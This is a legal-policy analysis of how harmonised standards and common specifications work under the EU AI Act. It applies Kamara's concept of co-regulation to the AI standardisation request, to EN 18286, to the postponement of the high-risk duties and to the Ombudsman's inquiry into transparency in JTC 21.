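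It is still an open question how much legal force a standard can have before it needs the safeguards of legislation. Marco Almada's review of Kamara's book in the *European Data Protection Law Review* praises its precise analysis and suggests that readers can answer critical questions within its framework, which the review treats as a starting point for further research. Kamara's 2017 article limits the possible answers, because she did not want public supervisors to take over the content of standards. Free access, court review and seats for consumer groups are compatible with that position, because the committees would still write the text. Giving the Commission a vote would be much harder to reconcile with the committees' independence.

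## How the concept fits the AI Act

The privacy standard developed under M/530 gives manufacturers no legal presumption of conformity. For the AI Act, the Commission has requested standards on subjects just as close to fundamental rights, but those standards will carry this presumption once they are cited in the Official Journal. Kamara's chapter in the 2026 commentary, *Standards, certificates, registration*, covers Articles 40 and 41 of the Act, on harmonised standards and common specifications, and Articles 44 to 49, on matters such as certificates and the registration of AI systems. A university record from 2025 lists chapter 21 under a narrower title, *Standards and common specifications in the AI Act*.

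In her November 2025 slides, Kamara names providers of AI systems among the regulated parties that standards serve. She also discusses a complaint to the European Ombudsman about the AI standards and considers it relevant to standardisation requests under all the EU's digital laws. But the five elements she used to classify M/530 date from 2017, so any conclusion drawn by applying them to the AI Act is not her own.

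### Articles 40 and 41

The Act sets out its requirements for high-risk AI systems in Chapter III, Section 2. A firm that sells software for ranking job applicants, for example, has to manage the system's risks, check the quality of its training data, keep logs, let people oversee the system and make it sufficiently accurate. Article 40, reproduced in the non-profit Future of Life Institute's online edition of the Act, gives such software the usual presumption of conformity with these requirements if it meets a cited harmonised standard.

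Article 40 offers the same benefit for general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, whose providers have separate obligations. But by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any standards for these models, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its researchers keep up to date. The Commission instead refers companies to a code of practice, which does not give them a presumption of conformity.

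The European Commission's *Article 41* sets out a public fallback. The Commission may adopt common specifications if it has requested a standard but either no organisation accepted the request, or the standard is late, does not comply with the request or does not adequately address fundamental rights. It may do so only if no standard for the same requirements is cited in the Official Journal or likely to be cited there within a reasonable period. The Commission must consult an advisory forum, and a committee of national representatives votes on the text.

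Common specifications give the same presumption of conformity as a harmonised standard. But while a provider who doesn't follow a harmonised standard can prove compliance in any other way, one who doesn't follow common specifications must "duly justify" that its own solution is at least equivalent. The Commission must repeal common specifications once it cites a harmonised standard on the same requirements.

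### The AI request and M/530 compared

The Commission initiated both requests, but CEN and CENELEC had already set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021, before the Commission made its AI request in May 2023. As with M/530, the Commission made the request before the law was final. Two years later it had to replace the request with its *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), which follows the adopted text of the Act.

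The new request covers ten areas, including risk management, training data, human oversight and cybersecurity. The Commission addressed M/530 to CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, but it addressed the new request only to CEN and CENELEC, which must take account of ETSI's work.

The Commission's involvement goes well beyond what Kamara described in 2017. In an annex to the request, it defines some of the terms the drafters must use. For example, "accuracy" means the system's ability to perform the task for which its maker designed it. Statistical accuracy is only one possible measure of that ability. Each standard must state which requirements of the Act it covers and which it leaves out. CEN and CENELEC must also gather expertise on fundamental rights and report every three months on their progress, including on who takes part.

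Commission officials also attend the meetings. In its 2026 reply to the Ombudsman, the European Commission says that seven of its officials are observers and counsellors in JTC 21, five of them from the unit that supervises compliance with the Act. They cannot vote and do not draft the standards. But in February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft standards and found problems, including with the level of detail in the technical requirements.

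Standards under the AI Act are also more closely tied to legislation. No law called for the standards under M/530, whereas Article 40 obliges the Commission to request standards for every requirement in Section 2. It even sets policy aims for the participants in standard-setting, such as promoting investment and ensuring a balanced representation of interests. This is much closer to the EU institutions' narrow definition of co-regulation from 2003, but it conflicts with their exclusion of co-regulation where fundamental rights were at stake.

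The target audience has changed most. M/530 addressed manufacturers whom the law did not bind, which was the source of Kamara's paradox. Under the AI Act, the provider who designs the ranking software is legally required to make it accurate. An employer who buys the software still depends on the provider's choices, but can now expect the law to influence those choices.

Manufacturers could therefore use a standard under M/530 as evidence for their customers, while providers can use an AI standard as evidence for the authorities. In the terms of Kamara's dissertation, both standards serve people who have to comply with a law, but only the AI standard brings a legal benefit to those who follow it.

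By these criteria, the AI request is a stronger case of co-regulation than the request Kamara devised them for. It also comes closer to the shared enforcement in Hirsch's definition, because a standard that carries a presumption of conformity affects how the authorities enforce the Act.

Kamara's objection that privacy by design was too unsettled for a standard also applies to parts of the Commission's request for AI standards. The Commission wants the standards to reflect the "generally acknowledged state of the art", which it defines as developed technology that the field accepts as good practice, not necessarily the latest research. Yet it calls their subject matter "technically complex and novel". Software engineers have kept logs for decades, but they have much less experience of designing a system so that a tired recruiter notices when its ranking is wrong. A committee writing a standard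 on human oversight therefore has to decide more of the content itself, because there is less established practice to draw on.

### EN 18286 as an example

EN 18286:2026, the first AI standard to be cited in the Official Journal, concerns the provider's organisation rather than the AI system. It deals with quality management, the documented procedures a company uses to control its own work. The standard came out in the summer of 2026, according to *ISO 42001 jetzt auf Deutsch*, an article on the German data protection website Dr. Datenschutz. The Commission announced its citation in the Journal on 19 October, as the Spanish engineering portal Ingenieros.es reported in *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026).

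If the maker of the ranking software follows this standard, it might record who may approve a new version, how staff check the training data and what they do when an employer reports a fault. An inspector can read these procedures and see whether the company follows them.

It is uncertain whether the company also gets a presumption of conformity with its duty to manage quality. That duty is in Article 17, which belongs to Section 3, and Article 40(1) grants high-risk systems a presumption only for Section 2. Read literally, the Act gives no presumption for the duty that the standard is about. The preamble of the European Commission's request supports this reading, since it links the presumption to Articles 9 to 15.

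Some evidence also supports a broader reading. Another paragraph of Article 40, on AI in products already subject to EU safety laws, mentions a presumption for both sections. The Commission expressly requested standards for Article 17. It also examined whether ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI in an organisation, could give a presumption for that article, which would have been pointless if no standard could. These are reasonable arguments about what the legislators intended, but a court might still follow the literal wording of Article 40(1).

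Even on the literal reading, EN 18286 may have some effect, because the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to cover the technical documentation that Article 11 requires in their other standards, "particularly on the quality management system", and Article 11 is in Section 2. The extent of any presumption depends on which requirements EN 18286 lists as covered.

None of this shows that the software ranks applicants accurately or treats women and men alike. The standards for those questions were still unfinished in October 2026, so even a provider with excellent procedures had no agreed test for either.

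The citation makes EN 18286 part of EU law under the *James Elliott* ruling, and after the *Public.Resource.Org* judgment the public can ask the Commission for a copy.

The case of ISO/IEC 42001 supports Kamara's warning that international standards do not follow the scope of EU law. The European Commission judged the standard unsuitable for Article 17 because it differed from the Act in its concept of risk and in the purpose of the management system. Many companies would presumably have preferred to use one standard worldwide.

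### Late standards and postponed duties

The Commission first gave CEN and CENELEC until April 2025 to deliver the standards. When it replaced the request that June, it extended the deadline to 31 August, about ten weeks away, but they missed that deadline too. The Commission also gave them two months to update their work programme, so the plan was due at almost the same time as the standards.

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for systems such as recruitment software, and a year later for AI in regulated products such as machinery. Because the standards were missing, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), dated 8 July, postponed the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028. It entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), six days before the first duties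 were due to start.

The Omnibus gives late standards as one reason for the delay, according to European Parliament Research. Problems setting up national authorities also contributed to the decision to amend the Act.

The GDPR applied from May 2018, four years before CEN published its standard on data protection by design. For AI, by contrast, the slow work of private committees helped to postpone the law itself. A standard can therefore affect people's protection before it is finished, and job applicants, for example, gain nothing from the sixteen-month delay. Providers had a reasonable complaint, however, because without standards they would have had to work out alone what the Act's general wording required.

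The standards may not be ready even with more time. The Commission's request for them expires on 28 February 2027, nine months before the first postponed duties begin, so the Commission may have to extend or replace it again.

### How much the Commission controls

In January 2025 the European Commission told Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy, that it was not responsible for the technical content of the standards. It accepted that including fundamental rights in a product safety law "might appear as a new challenge" (European Commission, 2025), and pointed to the passages on inclusiveness and expertise in its request.

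The group complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. It argued that harmonised standards are part of EU law, so the Commission must ensure that their development is open and accountable. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, the minutes and the working documents, and to make consultants name their clients.

The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked how the European Commission could disclaim responsibility when the Court in *James Elliott* had described the Commission's monitoring as detailed. In its reply of February 2026, the Commission said that the complainant had left out its statement that it can review finished standards and refuse to endorse them. It now claimed a central role before, during and after the drafting, but maintained that it may not interfere with a standard's technical content if the standard follows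 the proper procedure and matches the law.

That boundary is hard to draw in practice. When officials tell a committee that its requirements are not detailed enough, they influence the technical content, even if the committee chooses the missing details. The Commission has this influence mainly because the committee knows that a standard without Commission approval will bring no presumption of conformity.

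The Commission knows little about the membership of JTC 21. It told the Ombudsman that the committee's online platform shows only which national standards body appointed each expert, not who employs them. The code of conduct also restricts what participants may reveal about each other's identity or affiliation. An observer who does not know that three speakers work for the same company may mistake their agreement for a broad consensus.

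The Commission cited a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of those in JTC 21. This counts against the claim that industry dominates the committee, but outsiders cannot check the figure without a list of affiliations. The "independent" experts could also include consultants with industry clients.

Some groups outside large industry do have influence. SBS, which represents small firms, leads the working group responsible for the quality management standard, and the European Trade Union Confederation leads the task group on inclusiveness. EU grants help pay for this work. The consumer association ANEC receives about €1.37 million a year on average for all its work on standards, and the trade unions receive €366,000.

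The Commission rejected applying the rules for its own expert groups to JTC 21. Members of those groups must declare that they have no conflicts of interest, and this requirement would exclude the AI companies whose knowledge the committee needs. That is a good reason not to copy all the rules, but it does not explain why an expert from an AI company should not have to name the company.

The Commission's stronger legal argument for keeping the documents closed was that a draft has no legal effect until the Official Journal cites it, so the *Public.Resource.Org* judgment does not require the Commission to disclose it. The European Ombudsman, Anjinho, replied in a letter of 30 April 2026 (*Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*) that the Court had not decided whether the public interest also extends to agendas, minutes and lists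 of participants.

The European Ombudsman's decision of 25 November largely favoured the Commission. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration and concluded that the standards undergo a meaningful review of their substance before approval. She also suggested ways for the Commission to encourage more openness. Two days later, she publicly called on the Commission to act.

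The Commission's oversight under the decision is enough to support Kamara's label of co-regulation. Participation fits her concept less well, because people outside the committee still cannot see whose interests its members represent.

### Contested choices and common specifications

The European Ombudsman noted in *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* that CEN and CENELEC would have to make "broader discretionary choices" about protecting fundamental rights. For example, suppose the ranking software places qualified women slightly lower than equally qualified men, and the provider can reduce the gap but not remove it. A standard could set the largest acceptable gap, or it could require the provider to measure the gap and decide for itself what is acceptable. Engineers can work out how to measure the gap, but their expertise does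 not tell them how much unequal treatment society should accept.

This is an argument for settling such questions through common specifications. National representatives would vote on them, they would appear in the Official Journal, and voters would at least know which institution was responsible for them.

The European Commission defends the committees by arguing that turning legal requirements into technical specifications takes highly technical skills and industry experience. This argument is convincing for test methods, but much less so for deciding how large a gap between women and men is acceptable. The Commission's final assessment is a better safeguard, because the Commission can refuse a standard that neglects equality. But if two possible limits on the gap are both lawful, the Commission has no obvious way to use the assessment to replace the committee's choice with its own.

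One criterion in the checklist for that assessment is that standards should avoid interpreting legal requirements. This is hard to reconcile with Kamara's view, which lists the interpretation of legal principles among the things standards contribute. Her description seems more realistic on an issue like the ranking gap, because a committee has to interpret the law to set a limit, and if it sets none, it leaves that interpretation to each provider.

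Under Article 41, the Commission can adopt common specifications only after it has requested a standard and the request has failed, so it could not reserve contested questions for itself from the start. The delays already seem to satisfy one of the four grounds for adopting them, but the Commission told the Ombudsman it had no plans to do so at that stage. It was considering guidance to fill the gaps, and would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

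Common specifications would also be public regulation rather than co-regulation, because the Commission would decide their content. Kamara opposed that kind of takeover in 2017, although she was writing about voluntary privacy standards that carried no presumption of conformity. Article 41 still fits her model well as a threat, because it gives the committee a reason to take fundamental rights seriously while letting the committee draft the standards.

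The Commission's October 2026 proposal to replace Regulation 1025/2012 could change this balance by clarifying the rules on common specifications. It would also allow interim documents, which would help AI providers still waiting for standards. Faster adoption of ISO and IEC standards, an idea from the 2025 consultation that Kamara presents, looks less promising for AI after the Commission's verdict on ISO/IEC 42001. If Parliament and the Council have not agreed on the proposal by December 2027, the first high-risk duties will begin under the 2012 procedure, with whatever standards JTC 21 has finished by then.
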